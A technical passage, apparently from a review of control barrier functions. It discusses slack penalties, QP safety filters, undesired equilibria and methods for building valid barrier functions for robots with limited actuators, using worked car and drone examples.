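max over u in U of the smallest value of aᵢ · u − bᵢ,

where i runs over the constraints. This number is how much room the tightest constraint has under the most favourable action. It is negative exactly when no action satisfies all the constraints.

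In the simplest case, a drone has to stay within 500 metres of two fixed stations. It starts about 450 metres from each and is flying away from both at 20.45 m/s. The margin for satisfying both constraints is 12.0 m/s² at the start, but falls to −0.19 m/s² after one half-second step under an ordinary barrier-based controller. The drone could then still satisfy either constraint alone by thrusting sideways toward one station, but this would push it away from the other.

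Yang and He's controller predicts what the number will be one step later for each of nine candidate actions. Among the candidates that keep the number above a threshold, it picks the one closest to the ordinary controller's choice. If none does, it picks the candidate with the highest predicted value. They compared the two controllers on a task with four drones, from 20 slightly different starting states. The ordinary controller ran out of admissible actions in all 20 runs, after about 32 seconds. Theirs first intervened a second or two before that point and completed every run. On an easier version of the task, both controllers succeeded every time and the new one never intervened. The method looks only one step ahead, and there is no proof that this is enough. The threshold had to be 1 m/s² on the first task and 14 m/s² on the easier one, so a designer would have to tune it for each task.

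### Slack

A controller has to output something even when K(x) is empty. As *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out, an optimisation with hard constraints then has no solution and returns no action at all. The usual remedy is slack, a variable ξ ≥ 0 that lets the action fall short of the barrier condition at a price:

a · u + ξ ≥ b.

The actuator limits remain hard constraints because a motor cannot exceed them. The optimisation described in the next section minimises the distance from a preferred action plus a penalty on ξ.

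The form of the penalty affects which action is chosen. For the car at d = 20 and v = 10 with a preferred action of u = 0, the best admissible action without slack is u = −1.8. With slack, the optimisation minimises u² plus a penalty on the shortfall ξ = 4.5 + 2.5u, for actions between −1.8 and 0.

Suppose first that the penalty is λξ², with λ a positive weight. The minimum is at ξ = 4.5/(1 + 6.25λ), which is 0.62 for λ = 1 and 0.007 for λ = 100. The slack is never zero, because a very small amount of it adds almost nothing to a quadratic penalty but lets the action move closer to the preferred one, which lowers the objective by more. The controller therefore violates the condition slightly even when it doesn't have to.

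If the penalty is λξ instead, each unit of slack adds λ to the objective. Starting from u = −1.8, slack initially reduces u² at a rate of 1.44 per unit. If λ is above 1.44, any slack adds more to the objective than it removes, so the optimal slack is zero. If λ is 1, the optimal action is u = −1.25, which falls short of the constraint by 1.4. The threshold of 1.44 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the minimum u² would drop if the constraint were relaxed. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, state that in general the optimal slack is exactly zero if some action satisfies every constraint and λ exceeds the largest multiplier. Such a penalty is called exact.

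But the multiplier changes with the state, so a weight large enough to make the penalty exact at high speed may be too small at low speed. On the boundary at 0.1 m/s, for example, the car's brakes have little effect on h, and the same preferred action would need a weight above 320. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron used 1,000 in their experiments. Cheng and colleagues suggest values as large as 10¹² and report that the precise value hardly matters as long as it is very large.

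Under an exact linear penalty, positive slack shows that no admissible action existed, whereas a quadratic penalty can leave slack even when one did. In either case, the invariance guarantee applies only while the slack is zero, and the review by Kushwaha and Biron describes slack as turning strict safety into a penalty that engineers must tune and monitor. Quadratic penalties are still common. *V-OCBF* (2025), which accounts for actuator limits when training a barrier function, uses a quadratic penalty and reports slack close to zero throughout its experiments. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) uses slack as a training signal, subtracting a multiple of the largest slack from the robot's reward.

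Slack does not necessarily mean that all protection is lost. Cheng and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for the discrete barrier condition. If the slack never exceeds ε, then

h(x_(k+1)) ≥ (1 − η) h(x_k) − ε.

Adding ε/η to both sides and rearranging gives

h(x_(k+1)) + ε/η ≥ (1 − η) ( h(x_k) + ε/η ).

This is the ordinary barrier condition for the function h + ε/η, so a system that starts in the set h ≥ −ε/η stays in it. For the car, with η = 0.1 and at most 5 centimetres of slack per step, h can fall to −0.5, so the car keeps at least 1.5 metres from the wall instead of 2. A given slack per step can accumulate more when η is smaller.

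The lemma requires ε to bound the slack at every state of the larger set, including the states that were originally unsafe. At the edge of the larger set, this means that some action must stop h from falling further. The function that assumed braking at 8 m/s² fails this condition for every ε, because h falls even under full braking as long as the car is moving toward the wall. With that function, slack keeps the optimisation feasible but does not bound the violation.

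Two other approaches reduce the need for slack. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron relax the condition outside the safe set, requiring only that h not decrease. An admissible action then exists much more often, but nothing drives the system back to safety. Yun and colleagues derive their constraints from a backup controller so that the backup controller's action always satisfies them.

### Comparing actuator authority with the margin

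When the model is imperfect, designers tighten the barrier condition by a margin ρ, which uses up part of the actuators' range. The discrete condition becomes h(x_(k+1)) ≥ (1 − η) h(x_k) + ρ. For the car at d = 20 and v = 10, with steps of 0.1 seconds and η = 0.1, an action u changes h by about −0.25u metres per step. A margin of 0.25 metres therefore moves the limit from u ≤ −1.8 to u ≤ −2.8. A margin of 1 metre moves it to u ≤ −5.8, and the set is empty. Large margins can also make constraints conflict. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron found that a large margin made the conditions jointly impossible to satisfy on a cart-pole balancing task.

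They propose a check that a designer can run before training. For each constraint, the actuator authority is

A = Σᵢ |aᵢ| (u_max,i − u_min,i) / 2,

where aᵢ is the effect of input i on h in one step. It is the largest change in h that the inputs can produce by moving from the middle of their range to a limit. The check divides A by ρ and takes the median of this ratio over a set of recorded states. A ratio below 2 is a warning that the constraint may often need slack.

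For the car at 10 m/s, the authority A is 1.25 metres, so the ratio is 5 with a margin of 0.25 and 1.25 with a margin of 1. With the larger margin, the set at d = 20 is empty even though the ratio is above 1, because the ratio leaves out the braking power the car needs to counteract its own motion. At 1 m/s, A is only a tenth as large, and a median over many states can hide such differences.

Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron call the level of 2 "a heuristic, not a sharp threshold", and their results support this. They tested two simulated navigation tasks in which barrier conditions covered every safety limit. In one, a robot circled inside a square, with a ratio of 1.38 for the more demanding constraints. Their main method had no unsafe episodes and used slack on 0.3% of steps. In the other, the robot ran along a corridor, with a ratio of 0.91. The same method was unsafe in 26% of episodes and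 used slack on 10.6% of steps. The robot could push only in the direction it was facing, so it had to turn before it could move away from a wall, and planning that turn requires more than the one step ahead that the condition covers. Increasing the margin only led to more slack. Both ratios were below 2, so the check gave a warning for both tasks, although only the corridor task failed. The ratio was lower for the task that failed, but two tasks are little evidence for using the check as more than a rough guide.

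## Choosing the baseline action by optimising the derivative

An admissible set usually contains many actions, and a controller has to output one. For the car 20 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, with α = 1, any acceleration between −5 and −1.8 m/s² is admissible. The common selection rules optimise the rate of change of h, the effort, or the distance to another controller's action.

### The fastest increase

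The most cautious rule makes h rise as fast as the actuators allow:

u = the action in U that maximises L_g h(x) u.

The drift term L_f h is the same for every action, so neither it nor α affects the choice. If each input has its own limits, the chosen action is the same corner of U that shows whether the admissible set is empty, with each input at the limit given by the sign of its entry in L_g h. For the car, L_g h is −2.5, so the baseline action is full braking at 5 m/s².

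Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, apply the same rule to a learned value function that is positive at states from which the system can stay safe despite worst-case disturbances. They find the signs without computing a gradient. For each input, they simulate one step at its upper limit and one at its lower limit, keep whichever limit leads to the higher value, and train a neural network to imitate these choices.

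Control theorists call this behaviour bang-bang because every input is at one limit or the other. An entry of 0.001 in L_g h produces the same full response as an entry of 1,000, even though the sign of an entry close to zero means very little. Feng and colleagues give such cases less weight in training.

The car shows what happens without an exception for them. Suppose it has braked slightly past a halt and is rolling backward at 0.3 m/s. L_g h = −v/4 is now positive, so the rule selects full acceleration toward the wall. After a control step of 0.1 seconds, the car is moving forward at 0.2 m/s, and the rule selects full braking, which returns it to −0.3 m/s. The car keeps alternating between full acceleration and full braking, a behaviour known as chattering.

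Using the rule only as an emergency override doesn't prevent this. Suppose another controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², and the override takes over whenever h is zero or less. If h is just above zero at 10 m/s, one step of acceleration lowers h by about 1.5 metres. The override then needs about eight steps of full braking to bring h back above zero, after which the car accelerates again. Steady braking at 4 m/s² would have held h at zero throughout. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in filters that switch to the steepest action at the boundary, because sudden switching and bang-bang control together make the motion and the control signal jittery. The paper's smoother filters instead project the preferred action onto a set of safe ones.

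### The nearest admissible action

Projection means choosing the admissible action closest to a reference action u_ref, which may come from a hand-designed controller or a learned policy:

minimise ½‖u − u_ref‖² subject to a · u ≥ b,

where a = L_g h(x) and b = −L_f h(x) − α(h(x)), as before. This is a quadratic program (QP), the minimisation of a quadratic cost under linear constraints. With a single constraint and no actuator limits, one can solve it by hand.

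If a · u_ref ≥ b, the reference is already admissible and the best choice is to leave it alone. Otherwise the reference falls short by b − a · u_ref. Any admissible u must make up at least this shortfall, so a · (u − u_ref) ≥ b − a · u_ref. The left side is at most ‖a‖‖u − u_ref‖, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so the correction must have length at least (b − a · u_ref)/‖a‖. Only a correction in the direction of a achieves that minimum. Both cases together give

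u = u_ref + max(0, b − a · u_ref) a / ‖a‖².

For the car, a = −2.5 and b = 4.5. A reference of +2 gives a · u_ref = −5, which is 9.5 below the required 4.5. The correction is 9.5 × (−2.5)/6.25 = −3.8, so the executed action is −1.8. A reference of −3 gives a · u_ref = 7.5, which exceeds 4.5, so it passes unchanged. Every reference above −1.8 leads to the same executed action, which matters when a learner supplies the references.

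The least-effort rule, which control theorists call the min-norm controller, is the special case u_ref = 0, and for the car it also gives −1.8. How sensible the rule is depends on what zero input does. A car with zero input coasts, but a quadrotor with zero thrust falls. In their cruise-control program, Ames and colleagues therefore penalise the wheel force's departure from the force that cancels aerodynamic drag, rather than the wheel force itself, so the action with no penalty is to hold the present speed.

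*Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (Taylor, Singletary and colleagues, 2019) applies the projection to a Segway. A hand-tuned reference controller keeps the Segway upright. The safety function falls as the Segway tips further from its balance angle or tips faster, and the QP changes the motor command only when the barrier condition requires it.

With several inputs, the designer also has to define "nearest", because a turning rate in radians per second and an acceleration in m/s² have no natural common scale. A positive definite matrix G sets their relative weights. The QP minimises (u − u_ref)ᵀG(u − u_ref), and the correction then points along G⁻¹a instead of a. A large weight on steering makes the filter brake more and steer less, and a large weight on acceleration does the opposite.

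The closed form ignores the actuator limits, and clipping its output afterwards can break the barrier condition. Suppose two inputs are each limited to the range from −1 to 1, the barrier condition is u₁ + u₂ ≥ 1, and the reference is (1, −1). The closed form gives (1.5, −0.5), and clipping the first input gives (1, −0.5), whose sum is only 0.5. A QP that includes the limits gives (1, 0), which satisfies both the limits and the barrier condition. With a single input, moving the reference to the nearest point of the admissible interval solves this QP exactly, as long as the interval is not empty.

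Several obstacles usually mean several constraints and a numerical solver. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, keep the closed form by merging M safety functions into one:

h̃ = −(1/β) log( e^(−βh₁) + … + e^(−βh_M) ).

The merged value h̃ is never above the smallest of the h's, so the merged safe set lies inside the true one. It falls below the smallest h by at most (log M)/β. For example, with two functions both equal to 1 and β = 5, h̃ is 0.86. The merged function still has to pass the CBF test, because merging two conflicting conditions does not make them compatible.

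### How the rules compare

The table shows the car's motion when it applies each rule continuously from the same starting point, 20 metres from the wall at 10 m/s with α = 1.

| Rule | First action (m/s²) | h after one second | Where the car ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest increase | −5 | 7.4 m | Halts 10 m from the wall |
| Least effort | −1.8 | 2.0 m | Creeps toward the 2 m limit |
| Nearest to a reference of +2 | −1.8 | 2.0 m | Creeps toward the 2 m limit |
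| Nearest to a reference of −3 | −3 | 3.4 m | Halts 3.3 m from the wall |

The fastest-increase rule leaves the most room for errors in the model, but it stops the car 8 metres earlier than necessary and does not account for the task. It is therefore a reasonable fallback for emergencies but a poor reference for a learner. Least effort is a usable default when no better controller is available. The nearest-action rule is the most useful of the three as a filter because it leaves an admissible reference unchanged, as with the steady braking in the last row. However, it adds no safety margin beyond the barrier condition, so if the reference action is always to accelerate, the car operates at the limit of that condition.

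The projection is also smoother. As the car approaches the wall, max(0, b − a · u_ref) grows continuously from zero, so the executed action departs from the reference without a jump. Taylor and colleagues note that the resulting controller is Lipschitz continuous, as the invariance theorem requires, when h is a valid CBF and inputs are unlimited. This advantage is less secure in discrete time. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) points out that a filter that minimises only the present correction does not account for the size of the next one, so it can still chatter. The paper's filter instead predicts what the reference controller will do over several steps and minimises the weighted sum of all the corrections, which makes it intervene earlier. Another option is to limit how fast the input may change, but that limit needs careful tuning and has no effect on oscillations smaller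 than it.

Robotics has older rules of the same kind, such as potential fields, which steer a robot as if obstacles repelled it. *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields* (2020) notes that one can certify such a controller as safe by checking that its actions satisfy a barrier condition. In *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions*, Wei and Liu (2019) put potential fields, barrier functions and two other methods into one framework and ran them on a common benchmark. They then tuned the framework's settings to derive a fifth method, which was the best on safety and efficiency in the vast majority of the tests.

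### Adding a goal

A reference controller is one way to give the filter a purpose. The alternative is to write the goal into the optimisation, as Ames and colleagues did for cruise control. Let V be a control Lyapunov function for the goal. In the form that Ames and colleagues give in their 2019 survey, with κ as the required rate of progress, the program is

minimise ½ uᵀH u + pδ²

subject to L_f V + L_g V u ≤ −κ(V) + δ

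and L_f h + L_g h u ≥ −α(h).

H is a positive definite matrix that weights the inputs. The variable δ allows V to fall more slowly than required, or even to rise, with a penalty set by p. Unlike the slack in the previous section, δ relaxes only the goal.

Suppose the car's driver has asked for 12 m/s, so V = (v − 12)² = 4, and take κ(V) = V and H = 1. Since dV/dt = 2(v − 12)u = −4u, the goal condition is u ≥ 1 − δ/4. The barrier condition is u ≤ −1.8. The program chooses u = −1.8 with δ = 11.2, so the car brakes and, for the moment, moves further from the requested speed. If the wall is 60 metres away, the barrier condition has no effect and the program balances effort against progress, which gives u = 32p/(1 + 32p). With p = 1 the car accelerates at 0.97 m/s², close to the 1 m/s² that the goal condition requires when δ = 0. With p = 0.01 it accelerates at only 0.24 m/s². Fixing δ at zero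 would give the full 1 m/s² in this case, but would leave the program with no solution in the first.

Ames and colleagues proved in 2016 that the program's solution is locally Lipschitz inside the safe set, provided that the functions defining the program are Lipschitz and L_g h is never zero there. With just these two constraints, the solution also has a closed form, with cases that depend on which constraints are active. But they write that continuity is "not currently assured" once they add actuator limits. The theorem also doesn't cover the car's own function, whose L_g h is zero at a standstill. The program can be solved fast enough for real-time control, since similar programs without the barrier condition have run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars.

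### Looking only an instant ahead

All these rules judge an action by its immediate effect on h, V or the effort, and choosing well at each instant need not produce a good plan. For example, the least-effort rule for the car begins by braking at 1.8 m/s², the minimum allowed, and so has to brake at more than 3.3 m/s² two seconds later. The plan that minimises total squared effort over the whole stop begins at 3.7 m/s² and eases off steadily to zero over 5.4 seconds. Its total is 24.7, against about 29 for the least-effort rule.

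The loss affects performance but not safety, because h = d − 2 − v²/8 already accounts for the distance the car needs to stop. Keeping h from falling too fast now is therefore enough to guarantee that the car can still stop later. The objection applies to safety only when h omits something relevant to it, as d − 2 omits the stopping distance.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Control with Optimality and Stability Guarantees*, treat the loss as the price of speed. Solving the full problem, which is to minimise a long-run cost while never leaving the safe set, is expensive, and CBFs offer solutions that are "sub-optimal, but computationally efficient". Their own cost function takes some account of the future. Let the running cost be xᵀQx + uᵀRu, with Q and R positive definite, and let V* be the lowest total future cost from each state when one ignores the safety constraint.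 They choose the admissible action that minimises the Hamiltonian,

xᵀQx + uᵀRu + ∇V* · (f + g u),

which is the cost now plus the rate at which the future cost is changing. Completing the square turns this into (u − k*)ᵀR(u − k*), where k* is the optimal action without the constraint. Minimising the Hamiltonian is therefore the nearest-action rule again, with k* as the reference and R as the weighting. So the projection can inherit a good deal of foresight from its reference. It inherits none about the obstacle, because V* was never told that the obstacle exists.

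*Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) defends control laws built from the standard QP filter on different grounds, showing that they maximise a suitably constructed long-run objective. This is reassuring about their general behaviour, but the objective is fitted to the controller, so a designer who cares about fuel or travel time gets no guarantee about either.

### Stuck in front of an obstacle

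Short-sightedness can have much worse consequences than some extra braking. For example, suppose a robot in the plane sets its own velocity, so dx/dt = u. Its reference, u_ref = −x, points straight at its goal, the origin. A round obstacle of radius 1 sits at (3, 0), with h = ‖x − (3, 0)‖² − 1, and the robot approaches from (6, 0).

The gradient of h points from the obstacle's centre to the robot, opposite to the robot's motion, so the correction can slow the robot but not turn it. At (4, 0), on the obstacle's edge, the reference is (−4, 0) and the correction is (4, 0), so the executed velocity is zero. This velocity satisfies the barrier condition, and no other admissible action is closer to the reference. The robot therefore approaches this point and stays there indefinitely.

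With this reference, a nudge is enough to free a robot stuck at the head-on point. A robot that meets the edge one degree from that point slides sideways, and its angle from the point grows about twentyfold in the first second. A nudge no longer helps if the reference is (−x₁, −6x₂), which corrects sideways errors six times as strongly as forward ones. This controller also reaches the goal from anywhere when there is no obstacle, but with the obstacle, a robot that touches the edge within 53 degrees of the head-on point slides back to it.

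Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, found such a trap in the combined Lyapunov and barrier program. Their robot had the same simple dynamics, and a round obstacle lay directly above the goal. The robot never reached the goal, even when it started at (4, 4), well clear of the obstacle. For this robot, stopping points on the boundary can occur where the gradients of V and h are parallel. Whether such a point attracts nearby states depends on whether V curves more sharply there than the obstacle's edge. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) extends the analysis to the existence and location of every equilibrium for general control-affine systems, and proposes a modified program.

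In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) show that if the reference would reach the goal from any starting point on its own, every unwanted equilibrium of the nearest-action filter lies on the boundary of the safe set. The filter must be active at such an equilibrium, because otherwise the reference would keep the state moving. An active filter makes dh/dt equal to −α(h), and a state at rest has dh/dt = 0, so α(h) = 0 and h = 0. The combined Lyapunov and barrier program can also stall in the interior, where its penalty on control effort limits the push toward the goal to just enough to cancel the drift.

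The positions of these equilibria do not depend on α or on which valid function describes the safe set, so tuning α, which designers usually try first, cannot remove them. In the plane, some are unavoidable if the unsafe region is a single bounded obstacle. A continuous filter must send some trajectories around the left side and others around the right, and trajectories that start on the dividing line go neither way. Mestres and colleagues prove that, apart from degenerate cases, the unstable unwanted equilibria then outnumber the stable ones by one. This matches the example above, where the first reference produces one unstable equilibrium and the second produces a stable one with an unstable one on either side. The best a designer can achieve is a single unstable equilibrium, and a real robot with some noise would hardly ever stay there.

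A robot can also keep moving without ever reaching the goal. In the plane, a steep enough linear α rules out limit cycles, which are closed loops that a trajectory repeats for ever. Mestres and colleagues construct a limit cycle in three dimensions, using a reference that spirals toward the goal and a ball of radius 1 that is in the way. From certain starting points, the filtered state circles on the ball's surface once every 6.3 seconds. This loop, too, exists for every choice of h and α. Finally, for any linear system with fewer inputs than states, there is some safe set in which trajectories from certain starting states go to infinity under every controller that keeps them safe. No selection rule can prevent this, because it results from the combination of the safe set and the dynamics.

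### Optimising the reference and the filter together

Reis and colleagues avoid this problem by rotating the goal function V as the robot nears the boundary, so that the gradient of V never lines up with that of h. The rotation angle becomes an extra state with its own dynamics, so the controller has memory, unlike the ordinary filter. They prove that no equilibrium remains on the boundary if the inputs can move every part of the state and h is convex. In their simulations, every trajectory reached the goal.

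Chen and colleagues keep the ordinary filter and look for better settings. They adjust three things together: the gain matrix K of a linear reference u_ref = −Kx, the weighting G that defines "nearest", and the slope of a linear α. The function h stays fixed. Each round of training simulates the filtered system from a sample of starting states and computes the cost

‖x(T)‖² + 0.1 ∫ ‖x(t)‖² dt,

which is high for any trajectory that ends up stuck far from the goal. It then follows the gradient of the average cost through the closed-form filter. Because the cost covers whole trajectories, the training supplies the foresight that the filter lacks while it runs.

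An arbitrary change to K could produce a reference that no longer reaches the goal even without obstacles. Chen and colleagues prevent this by requiring the unfiltered system to have a quadratic Lyapunov function and using an update that satisfies this requirement at every round. The reference is therefore stabilising whenever training stops.

They tested the method on three planar tasks with the same velocity-controlled robot as above:

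- Inside a disk, the initial controller had two unwanted equilibria on the boundary, one of them stable. After training they observed none.
- With one round obstacle outside the goal, some trajectories initially ended at a stable equilibrium on its edge. After training all of them reached the goal, and the pattern suggested that only the single unavoidable unstable equilibrium was left.
- With five elliptical obstacles in a box, the initial controller had three stable unwanted equilibria and one unstable one. After training all that remained were unstable, and every sampled trajectory converged.

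These results show that a trap often arises from the combination of reference and filter, and that one can remove it without weakening the barrier condition. The proof guarantees that the reference remains stabilising and that training gets close to a point satisfying the usual conditions for a constrained optimum, but it does not guarantee that the stable traps disappear. It also applies only to linear systems with linear references, and Chen and colleagues leave nonlinear systems and references to future work. The test robot has no inertia, and a neural-network policy is not of the form −Kx, so it is still unknown whether joint training works as well for the controllers that reinforcement learning produces.

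## Building a valid function when actuators are limited

All of these selection rules need a valid barrier function. The car approaching the wall has one because a simple formula gives its braking distance, but most machines have no such formula. The lane-keeping vehicle's ability to avoid crossing the limit depends on its offset, speed and heading together, and a quadrotor's ability to do so in the middle of a flip also depends on which way its rotors point.

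The hard part is finding a set of states that the available actions can keep the system inside, since a function that describes such a set is normally a valid CBF. In *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) describe how designers often avoid this search by assuming either that force is unlimited or that the controller sets the velocity directly. These assumptions may do little harm on slow machines, but on fast ones safety comes to depend on tuning, and a controller that works in the test cases may fail in others.

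### High-order barrier functions

A high-order CBF deals with a safety function whose first derivative does not contain the input. The designer starts from ψ₀ = h and defines

ψ₁ = dψ₀/dt + α₁(ψ₀), ψ₂ = dψ₁/dt + α₂(ψ₁), and so on,

until the input appears, and then requires the last function in the chain to be zero or positive. As *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out, this keeps the system only in the states where all the earlier functions are zero or positive as well, which is a smaller set than h ≥ 0.

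For the car with h = d − 2 and linear α₁ and α₂, the chain gives ψ₁ = −v + α₁(d − 2), and the condition on the input is

u ≤ α₂ψ₁ − α₁v.

At the edge of the smaller set, where ψ₁ is zero, the car must be able to brake at α₁v. With a top speed of 10 m/s and brakes limited to 5 m/s², α₁ can be at most 0.5. At top speed the car must then stay at least 22 metres from the wall, although it could stop in time from 12 metres. The function based on the braking distance lets it get as close as 14.5 metres at that speed. A curved α₁ could also allow a shorter distance. Replacing α₁(d − 2) with √(8(d − 2)) gives exactly the braking-distance set, but the method has to differentiate α₁, and this curve is infinitely steep at d = 2.

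High-order CBFs take little computation to build because they need only derivatives of known functions, but the designer must choose the α's and then check the result against the actuator limits. Sometimes no choice works. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example of a system for which no barrier function can both keep the output within the desired limits and meet the definition of a high-order CBF.

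Another problem arises when some inputs act on h more slowly than others. Yun and colleagues used a high-order CBF to keep a quadrotor below a ceiling. Thrust appears in the second derivative of height, but the turning rates appear only in higher derivatives, so the CBF condition contains only thrust. The filter could reduce thrust but could not tilt the quadrotor away from the ceiling. The quadrotor never crossed the ceiling, but it typically flew 3.71 metres off a reference loop with a radius of 1.5 metres.

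### Computing the set in advance

Sum-of-squares search finds a barrier function and a proof that it is valid. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares, such as (x − y)² + 4x², is never negative. The designer writes h as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and a computer looks for coefficients that let it rewrite the required inequalities as sums of squares. Semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation, can do this rewriting. The proof covers every state in the set, not only those tested.

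The method needs polynomial dynamics and a safe region described by polynomial inequalities, so the sine in the lane-keeping model has to be approximated or replaced by extra variables. The computation also grows quickly with the number of state variables. Showing that a polynomial of degree 8 is a sum of squares requires finding a 35-by-35 matrix for three state variables and a 1,001-by-1,001 matrix for ten. Yun and colleagues add that the sets it finds are often much smaller than the largest possible one. The barrier filter in their lane-keeping test used a sum-of-squares function, and they blame this function for the filter's poor tracking.

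Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest possible set. It assigns to each state the value

V(x) = the maximum, over all control strategies, of the lowest h that the system will ever reach.

Some strategy keeps the system safe forever if and only if V is zero or positive. For the car moving toward the wall, the best strategy is full braking, so V = d − 2 − v²/10. In general there is no formula, so a computer solves a partial differential equation for V on a grid of states. The only error comes from the grid, and the method doesn't require polynomial dynamics. But with 100 grid points per state variable, a system with three variables needs a million points and one with ten needs 10²⁰. Chen and colleagues put the practical limit at about four variables.

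### Value functions from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can estimate a similar value without a grid. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, give the learner a reward of 1 for every step that ends in a safe state, and end the episode at the first violation. Under the best policy, a state from which the system can stay safe for ever has the value

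1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

If a violation is unavoidable within k steps, the value is at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). Suppose γ = 0.99 and every state from which a violation is unavoidable leads to one within ten steps. Those states then have a value of at most 9.6, while safe states have a value of 100. Subtracting any threshold between 9.6 and 100 from the value gives a valid barrier function. Tan and colleagues prove that a learned value function also works if its error is small enough at every state, which in this example means an error of up to about 45.

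The bound has to hold everywhere, including in states that the learner hardly ever visits. Tan and colleagues tested their method on CartPole, a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright. A standard network learned to balance the pole for an average of 493 out of a possible 500 steps, yet its value function met the conditions for a barrier function at only 48% of sampled states. A high reward is therefore poor evidence that a critic can serve as a barrier function. Limiting the network's output to the range that values can take raised the share of states meeting the conditions to 75%, but the share of states that the function classed as safe fell from 77% to 48%. Training the network directly on unsafe states also improved validity.

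In *Back to Base*, Begzadic, Shinde and colleagues (2025) build a filter from a different value function, which measures whether the system can both avoid unsafe states and return to a target region by a set time. The filter is meant to let a robot practise without a person resetting it after each attempt. They demonstrated it on a simulated cart and pole.

### Functions fitted to data

*Learning a Better Control Barrier Function* (Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2022) adds a neural network correction to a handcrafted CBF that is valid but too cautious. In one test, the true speed limit was 3, but the handcrafted function allowed only 2. The training loss penalises low values at safe states, high values at unsafe ones, and violations of the barrier condition. To obtain unsafe examples without causing accidents, the method simulates the controller on an accurate model of the system. If the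 simulated system becomes unsafe, a slower predictive controller takes over the real one, because the learned function is not guaranteed to be valid during training. After training, a low loss shows only that the conditions hold at the training points.

In discrete time, where the filter's optimisation is usually nonlinear already, a learned h makes it harder still. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *State-Action Control Barrier Functions*, therefore learn a function q(x, u) of the state and the action together. With signs chosen to match h, it must satisfy three conditions:

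- Every state in its safe set meets the safety specification.
- At each of these states, some available action has q(x, u) ≥ 0.
- Every such action leads to another state in the set.

The function q resembles a critic by design. He et al. make q quadratic in u and use neural networks to compute its coefficients, so the filter remains a convex problem even when q depends on the state in a complicated way.

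To produce training data, they start from a small valid function h₀ and extend it by k steps:

h_k(x) = the maximum, over k actions, of the lowest of h(x₀), …, h(x_(k−1)) and h₀(x_k).

Reachability calculations that start from h may yield a valid function only in the limit of infinitely many steps. Starting from h₀ instead gives a valid function h_k after any number of steps k, and its safe set never shrinks as k grows. The networks then learn to predict the value of h_k at the next state.

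A margin λ compensates for learning errors. Suppose that from every state in the set some action brings h_k to at least λ, and that the learned q is never wrong by more than Δ. The filter accepts only actions with a learned value of at least λ − Δ. That action always passes, so the problem has a solution. Any other action that passes has a true value of at least λ − 2Δ, which is nonnegative if Δ ≤ λ/2. The guarantee requires Δ to bound the error at every state and action. The quadratic form makes this harder because it cannot represent every function, and a larger Δ requires a larger λ, which shrinks the safe set.

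He and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated pendulum between elastic walls, a system with only two state variables. They ran it from 551 starting states near the edge of the safe set. With a learned controller, several runs broke the limits when the filter had no margin, but almost all stayed safe once the margin was added. They attribute the remaining failures of their most flexible version mainly to the solver, which did not always find the best solution.

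The data came from a known model, whereas in *From Learning to Safety* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) the same group learns q from recorded transitions alone, using a known CBF, an existing safe controller or reinforcement learning. The filter needs no model at runtime because q already includes the effect of each action. Its guarantee still requires a bound on the learning error.

### The backup construction

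A backup CBF avoids computing the whole set in advance. At each control step, it instead checks whether one particular manoeuvre would bring the system to safety from where it is now. In the form that Chen and colleagues describe, it has four parts:

- a safety function h_S for the specification itself, such as d − 2;
- a small base region where another function, h_B, is zero or positive, with a base controller that keeps the system inside it;
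- a backup controller π_b, which steers the system to the base region and acts as the base controller once there;
- a time limit T, called the horizon.

Let φ(x, τ) be the predicted state after the system has followed the backup controller for τ seconds from x. The barrier function is the lowest safety margin along this simulated run, or rollout, including the margin by which it ends in the base region:

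h(x) = min{ the lowest h_S(φ(x, τ)) for τ from 0 to T, h_B(φ(x, T)) }.

The function is zero or positive at a state x exactly when the backup controller, starting from x, keeps the system within the safety limits and has it in the base region at time T. The set of such states is controlled invariant. If the backup controller succeeds from x, it also succeeds from every later state on the same rollout, because the system is either still on its way to the base region or already there.

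For the car, suppose the backup controller brakes at 4 m/s² until the car stops, and the base region contains the states where the car is stationary at a safe distance. The margin is lowest where the car stops, after another v²/8 metres, so its lowest value is d − 2 − v²/8, the same function found earlier from the braking distance. The horizon T also has to be long enough for the car to stop. Stopping from 10 m/s takes 2.5 seconds. With T = 1 second, the construction would reject every speed above 4 m/s, however far away the wall was, because the car could not stop within the horizon.

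The minimum in this formula has kinks where it cannot be differentiated. The filter therefore imposes a separate barrier condition for each τ. Let Ψ(x, τ) be the sensitivity of the rollout, the matrix that gives the change in φ(x, τ) caused by a small change in x. After simplification, the condition is

∇h_S(φ) · Ψ(x, τ) g(x) (u − π_b(x)) ≥ −α(h_S(φ)), with φ = φ(x, τ).

The rollout determines everything in the condition except u, so the condition is linear in u and the filter is still a quadratic program. The difference u − π_b(x) appears because the prediction already assumes the backup action, so the system's predicted state at a given clock time changes only if u differs from that action.

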